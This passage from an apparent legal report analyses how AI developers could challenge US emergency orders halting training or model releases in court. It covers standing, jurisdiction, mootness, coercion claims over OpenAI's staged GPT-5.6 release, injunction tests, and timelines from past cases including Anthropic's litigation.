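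The government's best protection against a retaliation claim is a risk assessment made before the dispute began. Michael dated his memo March 2, the next business day after Hegseth announced the result. Test results that predate the developer's criticism and come from people not involved in the dispute would be far more convincing.

An order against one company gives that company stronger claims of retaliation and unfair procedure, but a neutral rule for the whole industry is more likely to raise a major question. A developer that defeats a retaliatory halt could also face a properly justified one soon afterwards, because a successful retaliation claim doesn't prevent the government from acting again for lawful reasons. Lin's rulings, for example, did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

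## Who can sue, in which court, and over what

A developer can have a good argument that an emergency order is unlawful and still lose because it sued in the wrong court, sued too late, or had no cause of action, meaning a legal basis for bringing the suit. A developer that receives a written order can avoid most of these problems with careful planning. A developer has much weaker grounds for suing if officials only make a request, as they did before OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026.

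### Who is injured enough to sue

Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff has standing if it has a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a court ruling would probably remedy. A company that must stop its training run meets this test easily. The order affects most other plaintiffs only through the developer, so they must also show that the developer would behave differently without it.

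| Plaintiff | Injury it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lost work and sales, or the threat of penalties | Very little, if the order covers its work |
| Customer | Loss of a model it was using | Showing that the developer would restore the model |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Lost business | Showing that the order, and not weak demand, caused the loss |
| Investor | A fall in the value of its shares | The company normally has to sue over its own losses |
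| Outside researcher | Loss of a tool needed for current work | A general interest in AI is not enough |
| State | Losses at a state university or other public body | It cannot sue the federal government just to protect its residents |

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that challenged the June export-control order, had a good claim to standing. According to MLex, its contract covered a model that its complaint called integral to its platform. Anthropic had called the order disproportionate, The Next Web reported, so Legion could plausibly argue that Anthropic would restore access as soon as a court allowed it. A customer would have more trouble establishing standing if the developer supported the order or planned to keep the model offline anyway.

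In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge California's vehicle emission rules, even though the rules applied to carmakers, because fewer petrol cars would predictably mean lower fuel sales. A cloud company that supplies AI developers could make the same argument about a ban on large training runs.

An investor usually cannot sue over harm to a company whose shares it owns, but it would have an injury of its own if an IEEPA order froze those shares. A researcher also needs a personal loss, such as losing access to a model partway through a study that depends on it.

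States can sue over losses to their own institutions. In the student loan case, Missouri had standing because a loan company the state had created would have lost about $44 million a year in fees. The Supreme Court warned in *United States v. Texas* (2023) that indirect effects on a state's budget make a weaker claim, so California would have a weaker case if it relied on income tax lost from shrinking AI companies. When plaintiffs request the same relief, only one needs standing for the court to consider it, so a customer or state would benefit from suing together with the developer.

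### Why the official is the usual defendant

The APA lets people sue over final agency actions that have harmed them. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts challenged the Commerce Department's method of counting overseas military personnel in the census, which had shifted a House seat to Washington State. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. It also held that the commerce secretary's report was not final, because the president could still have the figures changed before he sent them to Congress.

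*Constraining the Statutory President*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, points out that *Franklin* frees the president from the duties to consult the public and explain his decisions, even when his power comes entirely from a statute. Plaintiffs can still bring constitutional claims under the ruling.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), which Judge Lin applied to Anthropic, makes it hard to avoid *Franklin* by presenting a statutory violation as a constitutional one. Senator Arlen Specter and others trying to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard had argued that the president acted unconstitutionally by approving a list of base closures that officials had drawn up improperly. The Court rejected this argument and also refused to review the president's choice, because the statute left it to his discretion.

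A government lawyer could use these two cases to design an AI order that avoids review under the APA. If a statute let the president decide which training runs to stop, the Commerce Department could send him a report on dangerous ones and leave the choice to him. Courts could review neither step under the APA, because the report would not be final and the choice would not be an agency's. This would work less well once the department issued permits or fines, since those are agency actions. But some judges have refused APA review even of agency actions, where the agency was exercising a power Congress had given the president.

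A developer can ask a court to stop the officials who enforce a president's order, though courts are very reluctant to issue an injunction against the president himself. The Supreme Court refused to do so in *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), so the steel companies sued Commerce Secretary Sawyer. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), business groups sued the labor secretary, and the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against federal contractors that permanently replaced strikers. An injunction against the responsible official is normally enough, because the president relies on officials to collect fines, refuse permits and bring prosecutions. Plaintiffs often name the president as well, as the tariff challengers did.

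If the APA does not apply, the developer may need an ultra vires claim. The modern version comes from *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which a labour board put professional employees into a bargaining unit with other workers without the professionals' consent, which the statute specifically required. In *NRC v. Texas*, a dispute over a licence to store nuclear waste, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) limited such claims to cases like *Leedom*, where an agency has acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition. The claim is also unavailable if the plaintiff can get adequate review another way, or if Congress has barred all other forms of review.

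The Court complained that plaintiffs often relabel ordinary arguments about statutory authority as ultra vires claims. A developer arguing that the power to "allocate" computing services does not include the power to ban training could face the same complaint. Challenging a Commerce Department order under the APA would be safer, but that option exists for orders issued under the DPA and not for those issued under ECRA.

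It is less certain that this strict test applies to an order from the president. *NRC v. Texas* was about an agency, and the Court worried that ultra vires claims would let plaintiffs avoid statutory limits on judicial review. In the later tariff case, the majority decided whether IEEPA authorized the tariffs without asking the challengers to identify a specific prohibition. A developer should therefore cite the tariff case and make the detailed constitutional argument that Judge Lin found missing from Anthropic's claim.

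### A winning argument in the wrong court

Two groups of plaintiffs in the tariff litigation made the same argument about IEEPA. Two small businesses, including Learning Resources, sued in the federal district court in Washington. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. The government asked the Washington judge to transfer the first case to the trade court, but he refused and granted the businesses a preliminary injunction.

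The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with both groups about IEEPA but ordered the Washington court to dismiss Learning Resources' case, because the trade court has exclusive jurisdiction over suits that arise from laws providing for tariffs. The president had imposed his tariffs by changing the official tariff schedule, and by statute such changes count as part of the law. Learning Resources lost nothing in practice, because the other plaintiffs had sued in the right court and the Supreme Court decided the cases together. A developer suing alone in the wrong court would have had to start again.

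An IEEPA order that stopped a training run would not change the tariff schedule, so an ordinary district court would probably be the right place to challenge it, as in the TikTok cases. A challenge to a ban on importing AI chips could instead belong in the trade court, whose exclusive jurisdiction also covers embargoes on imported goods, unless their purpose is to protect public health or safety. If a president banned chip imports both to protect national security and to prevent an AI disaster, the parties could argue for weeks about which purpose counted, so a cautious importer would file in both courts.

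A procurement dispute can also split between two courts. Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, so Anthropic had to file that challenge there. The other supply chain statute, section 3252, has no such requirement, so Anthropic could challenge its designation under that statute before Judge Lin. Going straight to an appeals court saves a step, but that court holds no trial and normally works from the agency's file, so the developer has less chance to obtain internal emails about why officials acted.

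If an order cancels a federal contract, the government may argue that the developer must sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. The Supreme Court accepted that argument, at least for interim purposes, in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), when it let the government stop paying teacher-training grants. To stay in a district court, a developer should base its case on the order's effect on its wider business or its constitutional rights rather than demand payment under the contract.

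A developer can also often choose between district courts, because federal law lets a company sue federal officials where it is based. Legion is in San Jose but sued in Washington, where the judge would have had to follow the D.C. Circuit's two unfavourable ECRA decisions. A California judge would not have been bound by them but might have found them persuasive.

### When the government withdraws the order

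A court can decide only a live dispute, so if the government withdraws an order or the order expires, the case normally becomes moot and the judge dismisses it. Legion dropped its suit before that could happen.

President Trump's 2017 travel ban is a useful comparison for a 90-day halt on AI training. The order suspended entry from several countries for 90 days, and two appeals courts ruled against it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, but the suspension expired before the argument. The Court declared the first case moot and vacated the appeals court's decision in that case, so the challengers could no longer rely on it as precedent. By then the president had replaced the suspension with a new order, which challengers had to litigate again.

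Under one exception to mootness, the government cannot end a case by stopping the challenged conduct unless it shows that the conduct is not reasonably likely to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had removed a man from the No Fly List after he sued, and promised not to put him back on it based on the information they currently had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this promise was not enough to end the case, because the government might put him back on the list if he repeated his earlier conduct.

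The other exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end too soon for the courts to finish reviewing it, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. A 90-day order easily meets the first condition, but whether the second is met depends on who is suing.

Anthropic would have had a fairly good argument under either exception if it had sued over the June order. Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew that order without conceding that his department lacked the power to issue it. Anthropic was certain to release more models, and a Commerce official told Congress in July that the department still had tools to limit them. Legion's argument would have been weaker, because it would have had to show that the next order was likely to affect a model it was using. Courts also tend to trust a government's formal change of policy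 more than a private company's promise to change its conduct.

Even if a case survives, the developer may not recover its losses. The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages, and a ruling that an expired halt was unlawful would mainly help the developer challenge a later one.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is difficult to challenge because it does not order developers to do anything. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a "voluntary framework" within 60 days. Under it, a developer can:

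- ask the government whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model", a decision that the director of the National Security Agency makes using classified tests of hacking ability
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model
- work with the government to choose those partners

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) concludes that the order also gives the government no power to stop a launch. A White House official later told reporters that the order bars mandatory licensing, but the clause only prevents officials from using this section as the source of such a power. Section 5(a) preserves any authority agencies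 have under other laws, so the export-control letter that Commerce sent Anthropic ten days later did not formally contradict the order.

A developer also cannot sue to enforce the disclaimer in section 3(c), because section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The disclaimer may still be useful as evidence. If an agency claimed that the order required a permit, the developer could quote the disclaimer, and the agency would have to find a statute authorizing the requirement. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible statutory basis.

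The agencies finished the framework by early August, but the White House did not publish it. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. Axios reported in September that even the companies involved were essentially working from memory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

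Secrecy makes a lawsuit harder to draft, but it also limits what the government can do with the framework. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may not penalize someone for breaking a rule it should have published but did not, unless the person had actual notice of its terms. A small laboratory never invited to the meetings would have a strong defense against such a penalty. It could also request the framework from the agencies that wrote it and sue if they refused, though they would probably argue that much of the document is classified or contains trade secrets.

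### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners.

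Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer. The arrangement worked much like a licence if the government could veto a customer, but OpenAI was still making the decision if the government could only comment.

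After further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light." A White House official disputed the phrase, saying no permission was "required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

#### Would a court call this coercion?

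The best precedent for a challenge is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York insurance regulator, had privately offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed, holding that officials may argue and persuade but may not threaten legal penalties to make a private company punish or suppress someone's speech. To decide whether officials made such a threat, courts consider their words and tone, their power over the recipient, how the recipient understood the message, and whether the message mentioned consequences.

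The Center for American Progress argues that the Anthropic order acted as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing supports this, since the government had forced Anthropic's models offline less than two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the government's request. The two White House offices could not issue an export-control letter, but OpenAI knew that the Commerce Department could. Altman publicly called the limited release "bad news", and OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

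The administration's description of the episode as ordinary cooperation also has good support. No public evidence shows that an official threatened OpenAI, and OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. Developers had released models in stages before. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners, as The Information noted. Both companies already had agreements to give government testers access to major models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the government could not ask for a short delay without risking a lawsuit, it would have to either say nothing or issue a formal order.

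On the public evidence, OpenAI would probably lose a coercion claim, because its own statements would hurt its case and nobody has produced an equivalent of Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's. A message warning that a refusal would bring export controls could change the result. Even then, *Vullo* protects speech, so OpenAI would have to persuade the court that releasing a model is at least partly expression. The government would answer that it was worried about hacking.

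An APA claim would avoid the speech problem but would have to challenge a final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences, and a request that a company may refuse has no legal consequences. The two offices also might not count as agencies, because courts exclude White House offices that only advise the president.

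A customer left out of the preview would have to show that the government, not OpenAI, was responsible. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) failed at this step. They blamed federal officials for social media companies' decisions to remove posts, but the companies had their own reasons. The customer would have better evidence, because OpenAI said publicly that it had limited access at the government's request. But the preview lasted only 13 days, so the case would almost certainly have become moot before a ruling.

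### Why a developer may prefer to comply

OpenAI told its customers that it had agreed to the government's request because this was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. It was right about the timing, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. Suing might also have prompted the government to issue a formal order. But refusing has one legal advantage, because the government would then have to drop the request or use an actual power, and a court could review its use of that power.

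A developer also has to deal with the same officials again. It may want defense contracts, export licences or quick approval of its next model. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Just Security suggests that leading developers may also benefit from a private arrangement. If they help choose the trusted partners and write the rules, they can protect their position against smaller rivals. Fear of retaliation and hope of favours could both influence the same company, and a judge would struggle to separate them.

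The smaller rivals have more reason to sue but a weaker case. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. An excluded laboratory would need to show that it lost business because of a government decision, not a leading developer's choice of partners, and it might not be able to see the rules behind either.

Developers have since made further commitments that leave courts little to review. After meeting President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach. A company that regretted signing could stop complying, and would have something to challenge in court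 only if the government tried to punish it.

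## How quickly courts can suspend an order

A developer that sues immediately over a halt order can probably get a ruling on an injunction within three to six weeks. If it wins, it can resume work unless a higher court puts the order back into force. The steel companies in 1952 and the tariff challengers in 2025 both won in the first court but had to wait for the Supreme Court to stop the president's order.

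### From complaint to Supreme Court

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts and the legal claims. A developer can file one on the day it receives the order, along with a motion asking the judge to act before the case is over.

The fastest form of relief is a temporary restraining order (TRO), which a judge can grant within hours. It normally lasts up to 14 days. President Trump signed his first travel ban on January 27, 2017. The next evening, a judge in Brooklyn stopped the removal of people held at airports, and a week after the signing, a judge in Seattle suspended most of the ban. Officials were already detaining travellers in those cases. A judge asked to stop an order based on secret intelligence will usually want to hear from the government first.

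Anthropic asked for a temporary restraining order when it sued on March 9, 2026. Judge Lin held a conference the next day and decided to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction, to give the government time to respond and herself a fuller record. According to her March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had a week to answer and Anthropic had three days to reply. The government filed its last declaration on March 24, the day of the hearing, and Lin ruled two days later. The extra time helped Anthropic because the government's answer included Emil Michael's memo, which the company had never seen and which became its best evidence of retaliation.

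Section 705 of title 5 lets a judge who grants a preliminary injunction in an APA case also postpone the date an agency's action takes effect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) did both. Judges can require the party that wins an injunction to post a bond in case the injunction turns out to be a mistake, but Judge Lin set the bond at $100.

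The government can appeal immediately and ask for a stay, first from the judge and then from the court of appeals. Courts often grant a short "administrative" stay to give themselves time to read the filings. Lin delayed her own injunction by seven days so that the government could seek an emergency stay, and Anthropic did not object. The government appealed but never asked for that stay, so the injunction took effect on April 2, according to the law firm Jones Walker. When the government asked for another seven-day delay in August, Lin refused, writing for the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the government had complied for more than five months without identifying any harm.

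The last step is an emergency application to the Supreme Court, which either side can make. The Court can take days or months to decide. In 2025 it took 9 days to let the government stop paying the teacher-training grants in *Department of Education v. California*, but 106 days to decide the applications in *Trump v. CASA*, because it chose to hear oral argument.

### What a developer has to prove

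The test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The developer must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later ruling or payment could not repair, if the judge does not act now
3. the balance of hardships favours it
4. an injunction is in the public interest

When the government is the opponent, courts treat the third and fourth parts as one question.

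*Winter* shows that a developer could fail to get an order suspended even if the order would cause it irreparable harm. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises, to protect whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. The Court said that even if the whales would suffer irreparable harm, the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed it.

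*Nken v. Holder* (2009) sets the test for a stay. The party asking for one must make a strong showing that it is likely to win and show that it will suffer irreparable harm without the stay. The court also considers harm to others and the public interest. If a developer has won an injunction, the government must meet this test to suspend it. If a statute sends the developer straight to an appeals court, as section 4713 did with Anthropic, the developer must meet the test instead. Jones Walker notes that the stay test resembles the test for an injunction, but that judges apply the stay test more strictly when a company wants to suspend a final agency decision.

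Courts in California and other western states also use a more flexible version of the injunction test. If denying an injunction would hurt the plaintiff much more than granting it would hurt the government, the plaintiff needs to raise only "serious questions" about the merits. It must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that an injunction is in the public interest. This gives a San Francisco developer a reason to sue in California.

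Courts do not normally treat lost money as irreparable harm, because a defendant can pay it back, but they often do in these cases because a company generally cannot recover damages from the federal government for an unlawful order. A developer should therefore be able to show irreparable harm from a halt if it can document what each idle day costs. This is even easier to show for a direction order that requires the developer to hand over a model, since that cannot be undone. A licensing order is harder to stop early, because the government will argue that the developer should apply for a permit and wait for the decision.

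### Two courts weigh Anthropic's losses

Judge Lin found that Anthropic faced several kinds of irreparable harm. Three nearly signed deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed, and the company expected much larger losses over the year. Lin also treated the probable violations of Anthropic's constitutional rights as irreparable harm in themselves, and she did not require the company to prove that it had stopped speaking out.

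The government argued that an injunction would leave a hostile supplier's model inside national security systems. Lin gave this argument no weight because her order let the Pentagon stop using Claude at any time, as long as it did so lawfully.

On April 8, less than two weeks after Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic, under section 4713. The three judges agreed that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but saw it as mainly financial. Anthropic had not shown that its speech had been chilled during the lawsuit, and in their view a hearing was valuable to the company only for keeping profitable contracts.

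The judges also used Amodei's statements to question the size of the loss. He had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told employees that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app was second in the app store. A developer under a halt order will want to reassure customers and investors, but the government can quote those reassurances in court.

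The judges weighed these losses against the military's needs. A stay would have made the Pentagon keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical technology during an active military conflict. They described the choice as between "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judicial management of how the military obtains AI in wartime. They refused the stay without saying who was likely to win, and called the legal questions novel and difficult.

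The D.C. Circuit's strongest reason would not apply to most halt orders, because suspending a halt would let a company resume work on its own computers without requiring the military to buy or use anything. The judges' reluctance to override national security decisions would still help the government, as would their description of the losses, which a government lawyer could repeat about almost any order aimed at one developer. The government could also claim a much larger harm than it did in April if it said the halted model itself might endanger the public.

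### How judges weigh a claimed catastrophe

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote the balancing of harms as a formula. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win the case, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it.

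Suppose a court multiplies the harm each side would suffer by that side's chance of winning. A developer with an 80% chance of winning would lose $500 million during a halt, so its weighted harm is $400 million. The government says that resuming the training run carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $1 billion. The government has a 20% chance of winning, so its weighted harm is $200 million, and the developer gets its injunction. If the risk is 1 in 100, the government's weighted harm rises to $2 billion and the court denies the injunction, although the developer's legal case is just as strong.

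Few judges do this arithmetic, and *Winter* requires a plaintiff to satisfy every part of the test separately. But the example shows why the government would rather argue about the size of the danger than about the meaning of a statute. The formula discounts the disaster by the chance that the order is unlawful, because a court cannot protect an interest by letting the president use a power he does not have. The argument about danger is therefore weaker before a judge who is nearly certain that the order is illegal. In practice, a judge who believed that thousands of people might die would probably hesitate anyway, as Judge Warren did in the hydrogen bomb case.

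#### Secret evidence and the wind farm cases

The closest test of a 90-day halt involved offshore wind farms. On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management suspended work on five projects along the East Coast for 90 days. Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in US Courts* (2026) reports that the bureau cited new classified information from the military and relied on its own regulation allowing such suspensions. All five developers sued and had won preliminary injunctions by February 2.

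Judge Royce Lamberth reviewed the classified report in the case of Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island and Connecticut. According to E&E News' *Revolution Wind beats Trump in court, raising hope for other frozen projects*, the government was concerned that the turbines could disrupt military radar. Lamberth noticed that the Interior Department had taken a month to act on the military's findings, which suggested the threat was less grave than the government claimed. He let construction continue while officials looked for ways to reduce any risk.

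The National Law Review adds that Lamberth found no adequate explanation of how the project endangered security or how stopping construction would help. He also pointed to interviews in which the interior secretary had criticized offshore wind for its cost and its effects on wildlife, reasons unrelated to the classified report.

A judge can question an emergency order without understanding the technology involved, whether radar or AI. If officials learned of a dangerous ability in May and halted the training run in June, the judge can ask why they waited. The judge can also ask why the halt covers models that lack the ability, or why stronger security would not be enough.

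Judge Laurel Beeler of the federal court in San Francisco took a similar approach in 2020, when President Trump tried to ban the Chinese messaging app WeChat. A group of American users sued, many of whom had no good alternative for talking to relatives in China or to other Chinese speakers in the United States. Beeler accepted that the government had plenty of evidence about the threat from China in general, but found very little that banning WeChat for every American user would address it. She also noted narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices. She suspended the ban on September 19, the day before it was due to begin, and in October the Ninth Circuit refused to stay her ruling.

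The wind and WeChat cases are encouraging for developers, but an order halting AI work could be harder to block. The wind companies already had federal permits and had discussed their plans with the Pentagon for years, as the National Wildlife Federation points out. A judge could also see that a half-built turbine was unlikely to cause sudden mass harm. If the secret evidence were a test in which a model had helped design a pathogen, the government would have a much stronger case, provided it acted quickly and halted only that model.

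### Day counts from eight challenges

The table counts days from the date of each order. A first win is the first ruling that suspended the order or held it unlawful, and relief is the day the order stopped binding the challengers.

| Order | First win in court | Relief | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | Day 21 (April 29) | Day 55 (June 2) | An appeals court stayed the ruling |
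| WeChat ban, August 6, 2020 | Day 44 (September 19) | Day 44 | The ban never took effect |
| TikTok app-store ban, August 6, 2020 | Day 52 (September 27) | Day 52 | The ban never took effect |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Day 56 (May 28) | Day 324 (February 20, 2026) | Stays kept the tariffs in force |
| Five wind farms, December 22, 2025 | Day 21 (January 12) for the first | Days 21 to 42 | The last project won on February 2 |
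| President's directive on Anthropic, February 27, 2026 | Day 27 (March 26) | Day 34 (April 2) | Judge Lin delayed her order for a week |
| Pentagon's section 4713 designation, March 3, 2026 | None | None | The court refused a stay on day 36 and upheld the designation on day 206 |
| Export order on two Anthropic models, June 12, 2026 | None | Day 18 (June 30) | The government withdrew the order |

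The steel companies immediately asked for a restraining order, but a judge refused it on April 9, the day after the seizure. Another judge, David Pine, ruled for them on April 29. The appeals court stayed his decision the next day, and the government kept control of the mills until the Supreme Court ruled.

The tariff challengers waited far longer for relief. The Court of International Trade skipped interim relief and issued a final ruling within two months of the worldwide tariffs. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the lower courts stayed their own or each other's rulings, so importers kept paying until February 2026. Importers could ask for refunds, but a developer who lost ten months of research could not get that time back.

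Courts took longer to issue a first ruling on the WeChat and TikTok bans than on most of the other orders, yet neither ban took effect. The president's August orders gave the Commerce Department 45 days to define the banned transactions, so WeChat's users and TikTok had time to sue before they lost anything, whereas the June export order gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

The challenger controls some of the delay. Anthropic sued 10 days after the president's directive. The developer of Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind sued one day after its suspension, according to the National Wildlife Federation, and asked for a restraining order on December 29. The judge refused that request but granted an injunction on January 16, which was 25 days after the suspension.

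An expedited appeal can still be slow. The D.C. Circuit agreed on April 8 to expedite Anthropic's case and heard argument six weeks later, but did not rule until September 25, 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition. A second petition, over the Pentagon's refusal to reconsider, caused part of the delay because it required more briefs in July and August. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has overturned panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would delay the final decision until 2027.

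### Who benefits from an injunction after *CASA*

Until 2025, a single district judge could suspend a president's policy for everyone in the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* cites earlier counts of 86 cases with such injunctions during President Trump's first term, 28 under President Biden, and 25 in the first 100 days of Trump's second term.

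In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a dispute over an order limiting birthright citizenship, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges probably have no power to grant universal injunctions, which bar the government from enforcing an order against anyone, including people who did not sue. An injunction may go only as far as necessary to give "complete relief" to each plaintiff with standing.

*CASA* matters a great deal for an industry-wide halt, but hardly at all if an order names one developer and that developer sues. If five developers must stop training and only one sues, the other four may still have to comply after the first one wins. They could file their own cases and cite the first ruling, but another judge would not have to follow it.

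An injunction that gives the plaintiff complete relief can still protect others. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company needs an injunction that also stops the government from punishing that company for serving it. An injunction won by a developer's customer would cover less. If a court had ruled for Legion LegalTech in June, for example, it might have let Anthropic serve only Legion.

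Sohoni (2026) argues that *CASA* left open other routes to broad relief, including class actions, the APA, and suits by states and associations. Rhode Island and Connecticut have already used their own standing to challenge the suspension of work on Revolution Wind. Judge Lamberth granted them a stay and injunction in an order that Spencer Fane quotes.

#### Class actions

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a court can quickly issue an injunction that protects the whole class. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally approved a class of children affected by the citizenship order and blocked the order for all of them.

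A class must have so many members that it would be impractical to name each one as a plaintiff. There are too few frontier developers to form a class, so they would sue together. Thousands of customers or researchers who had lost access to a model could form one if their injuries were similar enough. The Federalist Society notes that Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *CASA* accepted class-wide preliminary relief, while Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, warned judges against approving classes too easily. A government lawyer would quote Alito and argue that a hospital, a student and a software company did not suffer the same harm from a halt.

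#### Cancelling an agency's rule

The APA tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Many judges read this as a power to vacate a rule, which cancels it for everyone. Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* points out that a footnote in *CASA* expressly left open whether the APA gives courts that power. If a developer challenged a Commerce Department regulation under the DPA, a ruling that vacated the regulation could free its rivals too. A judge could also use section 705 to suspend the regulation for everyone while the case continued.

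Vacatur applies only to agency actions that courts can review under the APA, so it does not cover an order from the president himself or, in most cases, an export-control order under ECRA. Judge Lin granted Anthropic a permanent injunction as well as vacatur partly because vacatur would not have covered the president's directive.

Judges can also leave an unlawful rule in place while the agency corrects it. They consider how serious the agency's mistakes were and how much disruption vacating the rule would cause. Lin cited an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit left an environmental decision in place because vacating it could have caused blackouts. The government would probably ask a court to leave an AI halt in place too, arguing that training could otherwise resume before officials had fixed their procedural errors. Lin rejected the request in Anthropic's case because the Pentagon's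 errors went beyond procedure and the government had shown no harm during five months without the designation.

### A realistic range for a 90-day halt

If a halt took effect at once and the developer sued within two or three days, a judge would probably rule on a restraining order within a week. If the government cited classified evidence, the judge would be more likely to refuse the restraining order than grant it. A ruling on a preliminary injunction would most likely come between day 20 and day 45. The wind farm injunctions came between days 21 and 42, and Judge Lin's came on day 27.

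If the developer won and no higher court intervened, it could resume training between about day 20 and day 50, allowing for a short administrative stay. By then it would have lost between a quarter and slightly more than half of the 90 days. Sunrise Wind, the last of the five projects to win, was losing $2.5 million a day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Offshore Wind Ban Blocked for Fifth Time by US Judge* (2026). At that rate, its six-week wait cost about $105 million. A developer paying for a large cluster of idle chips could lose much more.

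If a higher court stayed the injunction, the developer would probably get no useful relief before the order expired. In the table, higher courts stayed the injunctions against the steel seizure and the tariffs, which affected whole industries and were treated by the president as central to national policy. An industry-wide AI halt would resemble those cases, while a halt of one company's project would be closer to the wind farm cases, giving its developer a better chance of keeping the injunction.

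Several things could shorten the wait:

- A delayed start date lets a court rule before the order does any damage.
- A purely legal question, such as whether "allocate" includes a power to ban, needs little evidence. The trade court decided the tariff case 44 days after the small businesses sued.
- A developer that has prepared its complaint and its evidence of losses in advance can file on the first day.
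- Slow or contradictory behaviour by the government makes its claim of urgency easier to reject.

Other circumstances would lengthen the time a court needs to suspend an order. A retaliation claim may require internal emails, which the government can resist handing over. A dispute over which court has jurisdiction could take weeks. Officials could also change the order partway through, as Commerce did on June 26, and the parties would then have to write new briefs. A statute may also rule out interim relief. The government argued that the law governing Anthropic's petition in the D.C. Circuit did not allow a stay, but the judges did not need to decide the point because they refused the stay anyway.

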